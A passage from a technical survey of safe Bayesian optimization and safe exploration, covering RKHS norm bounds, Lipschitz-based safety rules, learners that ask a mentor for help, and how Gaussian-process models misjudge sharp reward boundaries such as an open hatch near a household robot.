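where $\hat r(\omega)$ is the strength of the component of the reward that oscillates at frequency $\omega$, and $\ell$ is the length-scale. The weight grows extremely fast with frequency. A ripple that repeats every length-scale adds roughly 17,000 times as much to the norm as a ripple of the same height that repeats every ten length-scales. To bound the norm, an engineer would therefore have to rule out fast ripples a thousandth as high as the main variation in the reward. Such ripples would have almost no effect on the Lipschitz constant. With a height of 0.001, they change the reward by at most 0.006 per length-scale.

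Guessing a very high norm bound doesn't solve the problem either, as the runs with a bound of 20 show, and people have little intuition for what counts as high. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary for control engineers, that SafeOpt-type algorithms can't at present ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on this bound.

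### Taking the Gaussian process out of the safety rule

Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), keeps the GP but no longer uses it to decide what is safe. It assumes that the reward is Lipschitz with constant $L$ and that no measurement is off by more than $E$. If the learner tried option $x$ and measured $y$, it adds every option $x'$ with

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

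A measurement of 1.2 with $E = 0.2$ gives the same lower bound of 1 as before, so with $L = 2$ and $h = 0$ the radius is again 0.5.

The measurement error is at most $E$, so the true reward at $x$ is at least $y - E$. By the Lipschitz condition, the reward at $x'$ is at most $L\,d(x,x')$ lower than the reward at $x$. Together, these bounds imply that the reward at $x'$ is at least $h$. The learner only tries options from the safe set, and the initial options are safe by assumption, so every trial is safe. This holds with certainty, not just with high probability, and it doesn't depend on the kernel, the length-scale or $\beta_t$, so the designer can adjust all of these during the search to make exploration faster.

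In the experiments above, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs, and had the best final performance of all the methods, at 90.9%. The proof already guaranteed that no run would be unsafe, because Fiedler and colleagues computed $L$ from the true function and kept the noise within its assumed limit, so this result isn't independent evidence of safety. The experiments show that the Lipschitz rule leaves enough room for exploration when $L$ is close to the true value, but not how the method performs with the kind of $L$ that a cautious engineer would choose.

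LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the learner eventually finds the best reachable option. Fiedler and colleagues could not carry the proof over, and they suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they never saw one in their tests.

If the noise bound $E$ is exactly the largest possible error, a safe option just above the threshold can still produce a measurement below it, and an operator who sees this may hit the emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore used twice the largest error in their experiments. No finite $E$ bounds normally distributed noise. A rating from 1 to 10 can be off by at most 9 points, but an $E$ of 9 would leave the learner with no safe radius.

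SafeOpt and LoSBO both have to compare options inside the safe set with options outside it, so they need a finite list of options. A grid with 20 values per feature has 8,000 points for three features and about $10^{13}$ for ten. A second variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid without changing the safety proof. Under LoSBO's rule, the safe set is a collection of balls around the options already tried, so the learner can search each ball for the highest upper confidence bound.

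### The Lipschitz constant has to come from somewhere

Replacing the norm with $L$ helps only if the designer can find a reliable $L$, and measurements alone can't confirm that a value is reliable. Bubeck and colleagues' bandit method estimates $L$ by sampling every part of the range equally often, which here would include the dangerous parts. Fiedler and colleagues reject such estimates because they require measurements that must already be safe.

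Restricting the estimate to safe options doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a motor's performance changes by 1 point per unit of speed over its normal range and by 20 points per unit once it begins to overheat. A learner that has tried only speeds in the normal range would estimate $L$ at about 1. It needs $L$ to decide how close to the overheating range it may go, but its measurements give no information about the slope there.

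Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving $L$ from physics or detailed simulations. This is realistic for a motor or a vehicle, where engineers routinely work out how sensitive the output is to each setting. Their argument is weaker when the reward represents somebody's preferences, which no physical equations describe. The owner could still estimate how much worse a slightly different speed might be, but a wrong estimate would void the guarantee.

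### Estimating the norm from data instead

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) keep the RKHS norm in *PACSBO* and estimate it during the search. They object that LoSBO's two inputs are usually unknown as well, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is itself delicate. The norm of the posterior mean is a natural starting point but tends to be too low, because the mean is the smoothest function that fits the data. They therefore train a neural network to predict the true norm from the norm of the mean and how densely the learner has sampled the range.

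Tokmak and colleagues add a second step to get a guarantee. They generate thousands of random functions that fit the measurements but vary freely elsewhere, then use the average of their norms, plus a margin for sampling error, as an upper bound on the true norm. In an example where the true norm was 1, the bound was 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so the learner is most cautious at the start. The guarantee holds only if the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions violate this condition, and they leave a proof that the search is safe to future work.

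They supplied that proof a year later. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, sort the random functions by norm, discard some of the largest and use the largest that remains as the bound $B_t$. With their settings of 1,000 functions, they can discard just under 80. They also do without a separate Lipschitz constant. As the first section explained, the norm itself acts as a Lipschitz constant if distance is measured with the kernel's own metric $d_k$, so the safety rule becomes

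$$\underline{r}_t(x) - B_t\, d_k(x,x') \ge h.$$

A single number now sets both the width of the intervals and the safe radius, so underestimating it makes the intervals too narrow and the radius too large.

In a test on 200 random functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for only two. With the same settings, the theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, that all trials are safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This is much weaker than SafeOpt's 99% guarantee, which requires knowing the norm.

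The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the norm of the true reward function is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues admit that this amounts to assuming access to the process that produced the reward function, and that it puts a prior on the function. The test with 200 functions doesn't show whether the assumption is reasonable, because those functions were also random sums of kernel bumps. The designer no longer guesses the norm but still has to choose how many bumps the random functions contain and how high the bumps can be. Data correct a poor choice to some extent, which is an advantage over a fixed guess.

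Tokmak and colleagues trained controllers for six simulated systems, changed the simulation (for example, by adding wind to a lunar lander), and let the learner adjust the controllers. It improved the reward on all six without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often crashed when given a low norm, and mostly explored little or stopped early when given a high one. The learner also tuned a real pendulum in 30 trials, all safe.

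Part of this success comes from using local norms. Tokmak and colleagues expect the reward to be roughest in unsafe regions, so even the true norm over the whole range would make the learner more cautious than necessary. In their example, a system's deviation from its target is multiplied by a constant $a$ at every step. With $a = 0.9999$, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With $a = 1.0001$, it grows to about 22,000. A norm for the neighbourhood of the options already tried can be much smaller than one that covers both cases. But the learner uses this local norm to decide whether to try an option it has not measured, and the example shows that a tiny change in $a$ can greatly change the outcome.

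The dispute remains open. The same group went back to assuming a known norm in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025), which deals with unusual kinds of measurement noise. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) review 110 hardware studies of controller tuning and report that most practical uses of SafeOpt-type methods still set $\beta$ to a constant such as 2 or 3. They think this can produce usefully cautious behaviour even though it often invalidates the guarantees. They also cite a study in which wrongly chosen GP parameters led to unsafe trials. Two of the reviewers, Menn and Trimpe, developed LoSBO, but the review still describes finding an upper bound on $L$ as "not trivial" and suggests a sensitivity analysis or a simulation.

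A learner can do without the smoothness assumption if some unsafe trials are allowed. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) describes a method that uses the outcomes of earlier trials to correct how cautious the learner is. The method keeps the share of unsafe trials below a limit chosen by the designer, whatever the safety function looks like, but the limit can't be zero. A limit of 10% may be acceptable when a chemist screens compounds in a test tube, but not when each unsafe trial injures somebody.

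### Asking a mentor when nothing similar is on record

SafeOpt can learn what lies beyond the safe set only from its own trials, whereas a robot in a home can often ask a person. But the robot has less control than SafeOpt assumes. The household determines what state it is in, so it can't choose to stay near familiar situations.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees a state $s$ and either takes an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let $p(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in a round when action $a$ is taken in state $s$. The learner never observes these probabilities. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of the $p$ values, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's. A single round with $p = 0$ makes the product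 zero, so good results in other rounds can't make up for it, as they could in the bandit problem.

The learner needs some reason to think that the mentor's answer in one state is useful in another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization. If $m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, there must be a constant $L$ such that, for all states $s$ and $s'$,

$$|p(s, m(s)) - p(s, m(s'))| \le L\,d(s,s').$$

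If the learner is in state $s$ and copies what the mentor did in state $s'$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most $L$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$.

A Lipschitz condition would compare the same action in two states. Local generalization compares two actions in the same state, and this makes it weaker if the mentor always takes the safest action. Suppose $p$ is Lipschitz in the state for every action. Then

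$$p(s,m(s')) \ge p(s',m(s')) - L\,d(s,s') \ge p(s',m(s)) - L\,d(s,s') \ge p(s,m(s)) - 2L\,d(s,s').$$

The first and last steps use the Lipschitz condition, and the middle step holds because $m(s')$ is the safest action in $s'$. So the Lipschitz condition implies local generalization with constant $2L$.

Local generalization does not imply that a Lipschitz constant exists. Suppose part of the floor is wet, and every action there has a 10% chance of causing an accident. The probability $p$ of avoiding an accident jumps from 1 to 0.9 at the edge of the wet patch, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Local generalization still holds, because all actions on the wet floor are equally risky and copying the wrong one adds no risk.

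The Lipschitz assumption fails when the right action changes at a sharp boundary. Suppose the mentor drives the robot forward when it is 11 cm from the top of a staircase but stops it at 9 cm, where going further would certainly make it fall. For driving forward, $p$ is 1 at 11 cm and 0 at 9 cm, so $L$ must be at least 50 per metre. If the mentor's action switches at an exact line, no finite $L$ is large enough.

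### How the learner decides when to ask

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate policies, at least one of which closely matches the mentor's. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The learner attaches a weight to each candidate and keeps a record of states in which the mentor has shown it what to do. In each round, it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
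2. Otherwise, it picks a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks up the action that this candidate proposes.
3. If the record contains a nearby state in which the mentor took that same action, the learner takes it. If not, it asks the mentor and adds the answer to the record.

In the first step, the learner gradually learns to imitate the mentor, so the chosen candidate proposes a wrong action in fewer and fewer rounds. In the third step, the learner carries out a wrong action only if the mentor took it in a state within some distance $q$, so by local generalization each one loses at most $Lq$. The total loss is therefore at most the number of wrong proposals times $Lq$. This also bounds the regret, because two products of numbers between 0 and 1 never differ by more than the sum of the differences between their factors.

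The third step can't trigger questions forever. Whenever the candidate's proposal is right, the mentor's answer adds a state that is more than $q$ away from every recorded state with the same action. A bounded set can contain only a limited number of such states, and wrong proposals are rare.

A smaller $q$ reduces the regret from each mistake but leads to more questions. With $n$ features, one way of balancing the two gives a total regret of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and a number of questions of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms and constants, including $L$. As $T$ grows, the total regret and the share of rounds with a question both go to zero. The bandit bounds bring only the average regret per round to zero.

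The convergence is slow. For a million rounds and states that range from 0 to 1 in every feature, the rates alone give:

| Features | Distance $q$ | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With ten features, the learner would ask the mentor in nearly three-quarters of the rounds and still have about a 50% chance of a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. These figures, like the bandit figures, are not forecasts.

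Unlike SafeOpt and LoSBO, the algorithm doesn't need to know $L$. Its guarantee weakens in proportion to $L$, but a wrong guess about $L$ can't invalidate it. However, the learner can't do better than its mentor except by luck, whereas SafeOpt can discover a motor speed that nobody would have thought of. The mentor also has to be available before the learner acts.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to problems where the learner's actions affect which states come next, including cases where a mistake can never be undone. Both the regret and the number of questions again grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

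### What is impossible without these assumptions

The positive result requires both local generalization and a mentor whose policy comes from a family simple enough to learn in an ordinary prediction problem, where mistakes do no lasting harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without the second condition, a learner that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if $p$ is Lipschitz.

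The proof uses small bumps, much like the lower bound for Lipschitz bandits. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal sections and tosses a coin for each one to decide which of two actions is right there. The loss from the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises to at most $L/(2K)$ in the middle, so $p$ is Lipschitz. A learner that has asked in only a few sections has to guess in the others, and is wrong half the time. If the states are spread evenly, its expected total loss is about $LT/(8K)$. With $L = 1$, a million rounds and 10,000 sections, the learner makes about half a million tiny mistakes with an expected total loss of 12.5, and its chance of getting through all the rounds is about $e^{-12.5}$, or four in a million.

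Without local generalization, a simple mentor policy isn't enough to avoid catastrophe either. Suppose the mentor takes action B in one narrow interval and action A everywhere else, and any choice that differs from the mentor's is fatal. The learner knows all this except where the interval is. If the interval has width $3/T$ and the states are spread evenly at random, at least one of the $T$ states falls inside it with probability 95%. In a million rounds with 10,000 questions, the chance that the learner ever asks about a state in the interval is at most 3%, so the learner causes a catastrophe with probability at least about 92%. Local generalization would require an infinite $L$ here, because states just inside and just outside the interval can be arbitrarily close together.

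## What happens to a smooth model at a sharp boundary

Every safety rule in the last section depends on how far an untried option is from options that the learner or a mentor has already tried. Such a rule can fail if the reward drops abruptly between them.

### Where jumps come from

Many jumps come from collisions. A robot arm that stops a millimetre short of a vase does no harm, but it knocks the vase over if it reaches two millimetres further. *Emulating computer models with step-discontinuous outputs using Gaussian processes* (Mohammadi, Challenor and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar effect in computer models of physical systems. A small change in the inputs can make the output jump because the system switches to a mode of behaviour with different equations.

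Lawmakers create jumps deliberately. Driving at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50, but it is an offence where the limit is 50. Consent also creates a jump, because it is a yes-or-no feature. Publishing a photograph of somebody may be fine with their permission and seriously wrong without it, even if the two situations are physically identical. There are no states in between where the reward could fall gradually.

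Some rules also allow no trade-offs. Suppose a clinic's software must never reveal a patient's records, however useful this would be, and usefulness ranges from 0 to $M$ points. The least useful outcome that keeps the rule must still have a higher reward than the most useful outcome that breaks it, so breaking the rule must lower the reward by more than $M$. If usefulness has no upper limit, no finite drop is large enough.

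A learner can't distinguish a jump from a steep slope that is narrower than the gaps between its data points. Most of what follows applies to both.

### An open hatch between two good scores

Suppose the household robot's owner gives a score of 1 to each of two spots a metre apart, $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. An open hatch between them, from $x = 0.4$ to $x = 0.6$, has a reward of −10, and the rest of the floor has a reward of 1. The learner uses a zero-mean GP with a squared-exponential kernel, an amplitude of 1 and a length-scale of one metre, and treats the scores as noise-free.

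The midpoint has a covariance of $e^{-0.125} = 0.8825$ with each scored spot, and the scored spots have a covariance of $e^{-0.5} = 0.6065$ with each other. Each score therefore gets a weight of $0.8825/1.6065 = 0.5493$. The predicted reward at the midpoint is $2 \times 0.5493 = 1.10$, the variance is $1 - 2 \times 0.8825 \times 0.5493 = 0.030$, and the standard deviation is 0.17. The true reward of −10 is 64 standard deviations below the prediction. Under the model, a reward that low has a probability of about $10^{-880}$.

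The prediction is also higher than either score. Because the prior mean is zero, the predicted reward falls towards zero away from the two scores of 1 and peaks halfway between them. The centre of the hatch therefore has the highest predicted reward on the floor.

A Lipschitz learner has the same problem. Two equal scores are consistent with a constant reward, so $L = 1$ seems more than large enough. With that value and a safety threshold of $h = 0$, the learner treats everything within one metre of each scored spot as safe, including the hatch. To allow a drop from 1 at $x = 0$ to −10 at $x = 0.4$, $L$ has to be at least $11/0.4 = 27.5$, which shrinks the safe radius to 0.036 metres.

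Even 27.5 is valid only if the reward falls at a constant rate over those 40 centimetres. If the whole drop happens in the last centimetre before the hatch, $L$ is 1,100 and the safe radius is less than a millimetre. A learner that starts at $x = 0$ then needs about 430 trials to cross 39 centimetres of ordinary floor. If the reward is discontinuous, no finite $L$ is valid.

### Error bars that ignore the scores

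Nothing in the two scores of 1 indicated that there was a hatch. Suppose instead that the hatch is at $x = 1$ and the owner scores that spot −10. The predicted reward at the midpoint is now $0.5493 \times (1 - 10) = -4.9$, but the standard deviation is still 0.17 because, for fixed kernel parameters, it doesn't depend on the scores. *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes* (Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani, 2014) calls this "a somewhat disappointing feature" of GPs.

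No spot on this floor has a reward of −4.9. The midpoint is worth either 1 or −10, depending on where the edge is, and these values are 34 and 29 standard deviations away from the prediction. The model has enough information to detect that something is wrong. The quantity

$$\beta = y^\top K^{-1} y,$$

with $y$ and $K$ as in the first section, measures how surprising the scores are under the prior. Its expected value is the number of scores, here 2. For scores of 1 and −10 it is 179, and the prior gives a value that high a probability of about $10^{-39}$. But $\beta$ doesn't appear in the formula for the variance.

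Practitioners usually respond by refitting the amplitude. With $n$ noise-free scores, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the squared amplitude is $\beta/n$, so the amplitude rises from 1 to 9.5 and the standard deviation at the midpoint rises to 1.65. Both possible rewards are still more than three standard deviations from the prediction. In the original example, with a score of 1 on each side of the hatch, refitting makes the problem worse because $\beta$ is only 1.24, so the amplitude falls to 0.79 and the standard deviation over the hatch falls to 0.14.

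Shah and colleagues instead treat the overall scale of the covariances as unknown and average over it, which turns the GP into a Student-t process. If both use the same kernel, the predicted values are the same, but the variance is multiplied by

$$\frac{\nu + \beta - 2}{\nu + n - 2}.$$

Lower values of $\nu$ give the distribution heavier tails. With $\nu = 5$, scores of 1 and −10 give a factor of 36 and a standard deviation of 1.05, compared with 0.85 and 0.16 for two scores of 1. The heavier tails raise the probability of a reward of −10 at the midpoint from $10^{-880}$ to about one in 200 billion, but a planner would ignore either. Shah and colleagues report that Student-t processes handle abrupt changes in the data better than GPs. Surprising scores can widen a Student-t process's error bars, but a learner that has never seen the hatch has no such scores.

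### One length-scale for the whole floor

Suppose the hatch is back in the middle and the owner adds a score of −10 at $x = 0.5$. The learner now has data from both levels. The table shows its predictions for two spots on ordinary floor, where the true reward is 1, with the amplitude kept at 1:

| Length-scale | Prediction at $x = 0.25$ | Prediction at $x = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −7.0, s.d. 0.02 | 11.5, s.d. 0.08 |
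| 0.25 m | −5.0, s.d. 0.59 | 1.4, s.d. 0.79 |
| 0.1 m | −0.4, s.d. 1.00 | 0.0, s.d. 1.00 |

With a length-scale of one metre, the model must fit a very smooth curve through rewards of 1, −10 and 1. The curve is far too low on the way into the hatch, then rises so steeply on the other side that it overshoots. At $x = 1.25$, the predicted reward is more than ten times the true one, with almost no uncertainty. The observation at the hatch has thus made the model's predictions worse on ordinary floor and given a planner a strong but false reason to go to $x = 1.25$.

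With a length-scale of 10 centimetres, the overshoot disappears, but the model learns almost nothing from the scores. If the learner fits the amplitude and the length-scale together, maximum likelihood selects the shortest of the three length-scales, and the standard deviation at $x = 0.25$ rises to 5.8. The resulting uncertainty range covers the true reward but is too wide to be useful.

More scores help, but a short length-scale requires many of them. With an amplitude of 1, scores have to be about one length-scale apart to bring the standard deviation midway between two neighbours down to 0.17. Shortening the length-scale from one metre to 10 centimetres therefore takes ten times as many scores along a line and a hundred times as many on a floor, most of them in places where the reward doesn't change.

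Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates*, illustrate the same trade-off with 100 noise-free points from a one-dimensional function with a jump. A stationary GP blurred the jump. They also compared GPs with a neural network that predicts the whole distribution of the output. On test functions with jumps, the network scored 11% to 26% better on a standard measure of whether probabilistic predictions are accurate and suitably confident. GPs did better on smooth functions, where their prior is correct.

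However, Polson and Sokolov used different training weights for the network on functions with jumps, and on two of these functions the default weights made the score three to four times worse. They recommend the special weights if the outputs fall into two clusters or if the designer knows of sharp boundaries. If the data came from only one side of a boundary, the outputs would form one cluster, so the first condition would not be met.

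Mohammadi and colleagues tested GPs on a step function that is −1 when the first feature is negative or zero and +1 when it is positive. They used two or five features, with 20 or 50 evenly spread training points, repeated each test with 20 training sets, and fitted the kernel parameters by maximum likelihood. The squared-exponential and Matérn $\nu = 3/2$ kernels had larger errors than every other method tested, including kernels suited to jumps. In their illustrations, the Matérn fit missed the jump and was also poor in the flat regions on both sides, as in the hatch example. Their error measure averages over the whole space, so it captures the damage to the overall fit but not the size of the error right beside the jump, where a safety rule depends on the model.

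A single length-scale can also fail across tasks. In *One for All*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, whose layers perform kernel regression. They used it to estimate value functions, which give the expected total future reward from each state, for five simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld collection. A temperature parameter acts as the length-scale. A temperature of 10 worked for four of the tasks, but the fifth, pressing a button, required 2.5. Models trained on any of the four diverged on the button task. He and colleagues explain that no single fixed kernel is best for both a value function that varies slowly and one with sharp local structure.

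### No finite norm allows a jump

The first section gave the bound $|r(s) - r(s')| \le \|r\|_k\, d_k(s,s')$ for any function $r$ in a kernel's RKHS. If the kernel is continuous, the distance $d_k$ shrinks to zero as two states approach each other, and so does the difference between their rewards. Every function in the RKHS is therefore continuous, so a reward with a jump has no RKHS norm.

A function with a steep slope can have a finite norm, but that norm is very large. With the kernel from the hatch example, a drop of 11 points within one centimetre requires a norm of at least 1,100, while the smoothest function through the two scores of 1 has a norm of 1.1. Even if the designer knew to allow for 1,100, the worst-case bounds on the reward midway between the two scored points would be −191 and 193. The learner therefore gets no useful information about the floor between the scores from a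 norm bound high enough to be valid.

As noted in the bandit section, common kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as the designer likes. But Fiedler and colleagues warn that belonging to a kernel's RKHS is a much stricter condition. A function can belong to the RKHS of one kernel but not to that of the same type of kernel with different parameters. They add that methods designed to handle a wrong kernel don't solve this problem in safe exploration, because their error bounds have the wrong form or the algorithms might try unsafe options.

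Work on safe exploration nevertheless starts from this condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) assumes that the reward and safety functions both have bounded norm. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) assumes that the learner knows an upper bound on the norm of the function that determines which actions are safe. These assumptions are plausible if the safety function measures a quantity that changes gradually, such as the temperature of a motor or the distance to the hatch, but false if it records whether the robot has fallen in.

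### Smoothness estimated from safe places

If the designer doesn't know the length-scale, the learner normally fits it to the data. With a score of 1 on each side of the hatch, the fit goes wrong in an extreme way. Let $\rho$ be the correlation that the kernel assigns to the two scored spots, which approaches 1 as the length-scale grows. Maximum likelihood picks the length-scale that minimises

$$\frac{2}{1+\rho} + \log(1 - \rho^2).$$

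As $\rho$ approaches 1, the first term falls to 1 and the second falls without limit, so the best length-scale is infinite. The fitted model then predicts a reward of 1 everywhere, including over the hatch, with a standard deviation of zero.

Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, prove that this happens for Matérn-type kernels, among others, whenever there are at least two noise-free observations and all differ from the prior mean by the same amount. Adding more identical scores doesn't change the result. Karvonen and Oates think such data can plausibly arise, for example when a search for a good option covers a region where the objective is constant. A learner that stays on a safe, level floor would also collect such data.

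Obvious fixes don't help much. The length-scale estimate is still infinite if the learner also fits the amplitude or estimates the prior mean from the data. Assuming that the scores contain noise solves the problem in theory, but Karvonen and Oates still got infinite length-scales in numerical experiments when the assumed noise was large enough. A prior on the length-scale keeps the estimate finite but also largely determines it, so they consider this approach rather arbitrary.

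Suppose the learner instead has scores of 1 and −10. With the amplitude fixed at 1, the likelihood keeps rising as the length-scale shrinks towards zero. So the same procedure gives opposite answers depending on whether the learner has data from beyond the edge, which a safe learner is designed not to collect.

Methods that estimate other measures of smoothness face the same difficulty. In Tokmak and colleagues' estimate of the RKHS norm, every measurement comes from an option the learner has already judged safe. Only the random functions they use allow for rougher behaviour elsewhere.

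Slope estimates can work quite well if the learner can sample in every direction. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, estimated how fast a controller's performance falls when the task changes. In one test, controllers balanced a pole on a simulated cart, and the tasks differed in pole length and cart mass. Cho and colleagues took the steepest fall they could find around a task, added 10%, and calculated how far the task could change before performance dropped by more than a set tolerance. They then checked 4,580 new tasks within these limits. Performance dropped by more than the tolerance in only 23, and by 1.37 times the tolerance in the worst case. But their estimates could draw on tasks where the controllers failed, and failure in a simulation does no harm.

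### Experts keep away from the edge

A learner that watches a competent owner steer the robot won't see what happens in the hatch, because the owner never steers it there. The more dangerous a place is, the fewer demonstrations there are of what happens in it.

Suppose the owner stops the robot at $x = 0.3$ and can move it to 0.2, where the reward is 1, or to 0.4, in the hatch, where the reward is −10. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the demonstration ends after this move, the maximum-entropy model of the expert gives the move into the hatch a probability of about 1 in 20,000, so the learner's data will probably never include it.

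In the data, the owner chooses the safe spot every time, but the smoothness prior shrinks the estimated difference in reward between neighbouring spots, as in the earlier example of an owner stepping left or right. The true difference is 11. If the owner chooses the safe spot 10 times out of 10, the most probable difference under the model is 0.17, and after 1,000 out of 1,000 it is 2.8.

In practice, the learner gets even less evidence, since an owner has no reason to stop at the edge of a hatch a thousand times. More often, the owner takes the robot the long way round. If the detour loses two points for time and energy, choosing it suggests that the direct route would lose more than two, but the actual loss could be 3 or 3,000. The detour also doesn't show which part of the direct route is the problem.

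GPIRL handled the jumps in objectworld, but the binary features or the warped kernel helped. The 30% of moves that went in a random direction probably also carried many demonstrations across the boundaries, and few owners would accept so many accidental crossings near an open hatch.

### What a planner does with the error

An error in the reward matters only through the actions it leads to. Suppose the estimated reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward in every state, and the learner knows how its actions change the state. Rewards $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as immediate ones, so the estimated and true totals for any policy differ by at most

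$$\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Cho and colleagues use the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ to bound how much a controller's performance changes between tasks with different rewards. Applying the bound once to the policy that is best for the estimated reward and once to the truly best policy shows that the first falls short of the second by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

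In the hatch example, $\varepsilon$ is at least 11.1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is at least 222 points. But rewards on this floor range from −10 to 1, so no policy can fall short of another by more than $11/(1-\gamma) = 110$ points. A robot that drops into the hatch at the first step and can't get out loses this full amount. The bound is vacuous because it is more than twice the largest possible loss.

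More data doesn't help as long as the model is continuous. A continuous function must be off by at least half the height of a jump on one side or the other, as shown in the bandit section. Half the height here is 5.5, so the bound $2 \times 5.5/(1-\gamma)$ is again 110. When a jump spans the whole range of rewards, this bound can't rule out the worst possible outcome for any continuous reward model.

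The bound assumes that the error lies where it does the most harm. Cho and colleagues construct a family of tasks that differ as much as possible in what happens after one state, and show that a controller that never reaches this state performs identically in all of them. By the same logic, a robot that copies the owner's routes around the hatch is safe however wrong its estimate of the hatch is. For the same reason, checking the learned reward on the owner's routes cannot reveal the error. The error becomes dangerous when the robot plans its own routes, because it then looks for states with a high estimated reward, and the estimate is highest over the hatch.

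A cautious planner commonly subtracts two standard deviations from each predicted reward and rules out any state where the result is below zero. At the centre of the hatch, this gives $1.10 - 2 \times 0.17 = 0.75$, so the planner lets the robot drive across. Subtracting four standard deviations still leaves 0.40. The planner would have to subtract 6.3 to rule out the centre of the hatch, and it would then rule out the same spot on a solid floor, because the two scored spots would have the same scores. For the result to be as low as the true reward, it would have to subtract 64 standard deviations, and the robot could then move no more than about 2.5 centimetres from either scored spot.

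In MetaWorld tasks, He and colleagues measured errors that build up near jumps in the value function. They report that the tasks' original rewards make this function highly discontinuous, which violates the assumptions of their kernel method. They followed a trained model through one episode of a task in which a robot arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere. At each step, they computed the temporal-difference error, which compares the predicted value of a state with the reward received plus the discounted predicted value of the next state. The error was close to zero early in the episode but later grew to about 10, while the values themselves were around 100. Their main results therefore cover only the early part of each episode.

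He et al. consider an error of this size substantially smaller than the values, and attribute it to the environment rather than the model. But with their discount factor of 0.9, an error of 10 at every step can add up to an error of 100 in the value, as large as the value itself. Rescaling the rewards, as they suggest, would make the error smaller in absolute terms, but it would also shrink the values by the same factor and leave the jumps where they are.

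### Does noise smooth the jump away?

A defender of smooth models could object that a robot never ends up exactly where it aims. If it aims at $x$ and its actual position is normally distributed around $x$ with standard deviation $s$, what matters for planning is the expected reward of aiming at $x$. Near an edge where the reward drops by $J$, this expected reward falls gradually, following the curve of the cumulative normal distribution. Its steepest slope is

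$$\frac{J}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

So the expected reward has a finite Lipschitz constant even though the reward has none, but the constant is large. With $J = 11$ and a positional error of 5 centimetres, the slope reaches 88 points per metre, more than three times the 27.5 that already seemed too restrictive. The safe radius around a score of 1 is then 11 millimetres. To bring the slope down to 1 point per metre, the positional error would have to be about 73 centimetres, and a robot that inaccurate would land in the hatch 9% of the time when aiming at $x = 0$.

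The blurred hatch is still not smooth enough for the squared-exponential kernel unless $s$ is at least $\ell/\sqrt{2}$, which is 71 centimetres for a length-scale of one metre. Blurring multiplies the component of the reward at frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-s^2\omega^2/2}$, but the squared norm, by the formula in the last section, weights the square of that component by $e^{\ell^2\omega^2/2}$, so a narrower blur leaves the norm infinite. Ordinary noise also barely reduces the error in the prediction. With a positional error of 5 centimetres, the expected reward of aiming at the centre of the hatch is −9.5 instead of −10, and the prediction of 1.10 is off by 61 standard deviations instead of 64.

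Noise smooths the edge only if it is in the robot's position. If the noise is in the owner's scores, averaging many scores of the same spot gives its true reward, which still jumps at the edge. The slope also depends on the robot's accuracy. If the owner buys a robot with a positional error of 5 millimetres instead of 5 centimetres, the slope becomes ten times as steep, so a Lipschitz constant that was valid for the old robot is invalid for the new one.

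Smoothing the expected reward also hides the risk of a single trial. With a positional error of 5 centimetres, aiming at $x = 0.3$ has an expected reward of 0.75, above the threshold of zero, but the robot falls into the hatch about once in 44 attempts. The designer could limit the probability of falling instead of setting a threshold on the expected reward, but the learner would have to estimate a probability that rises from 2% to 50% within 10 centimetres.

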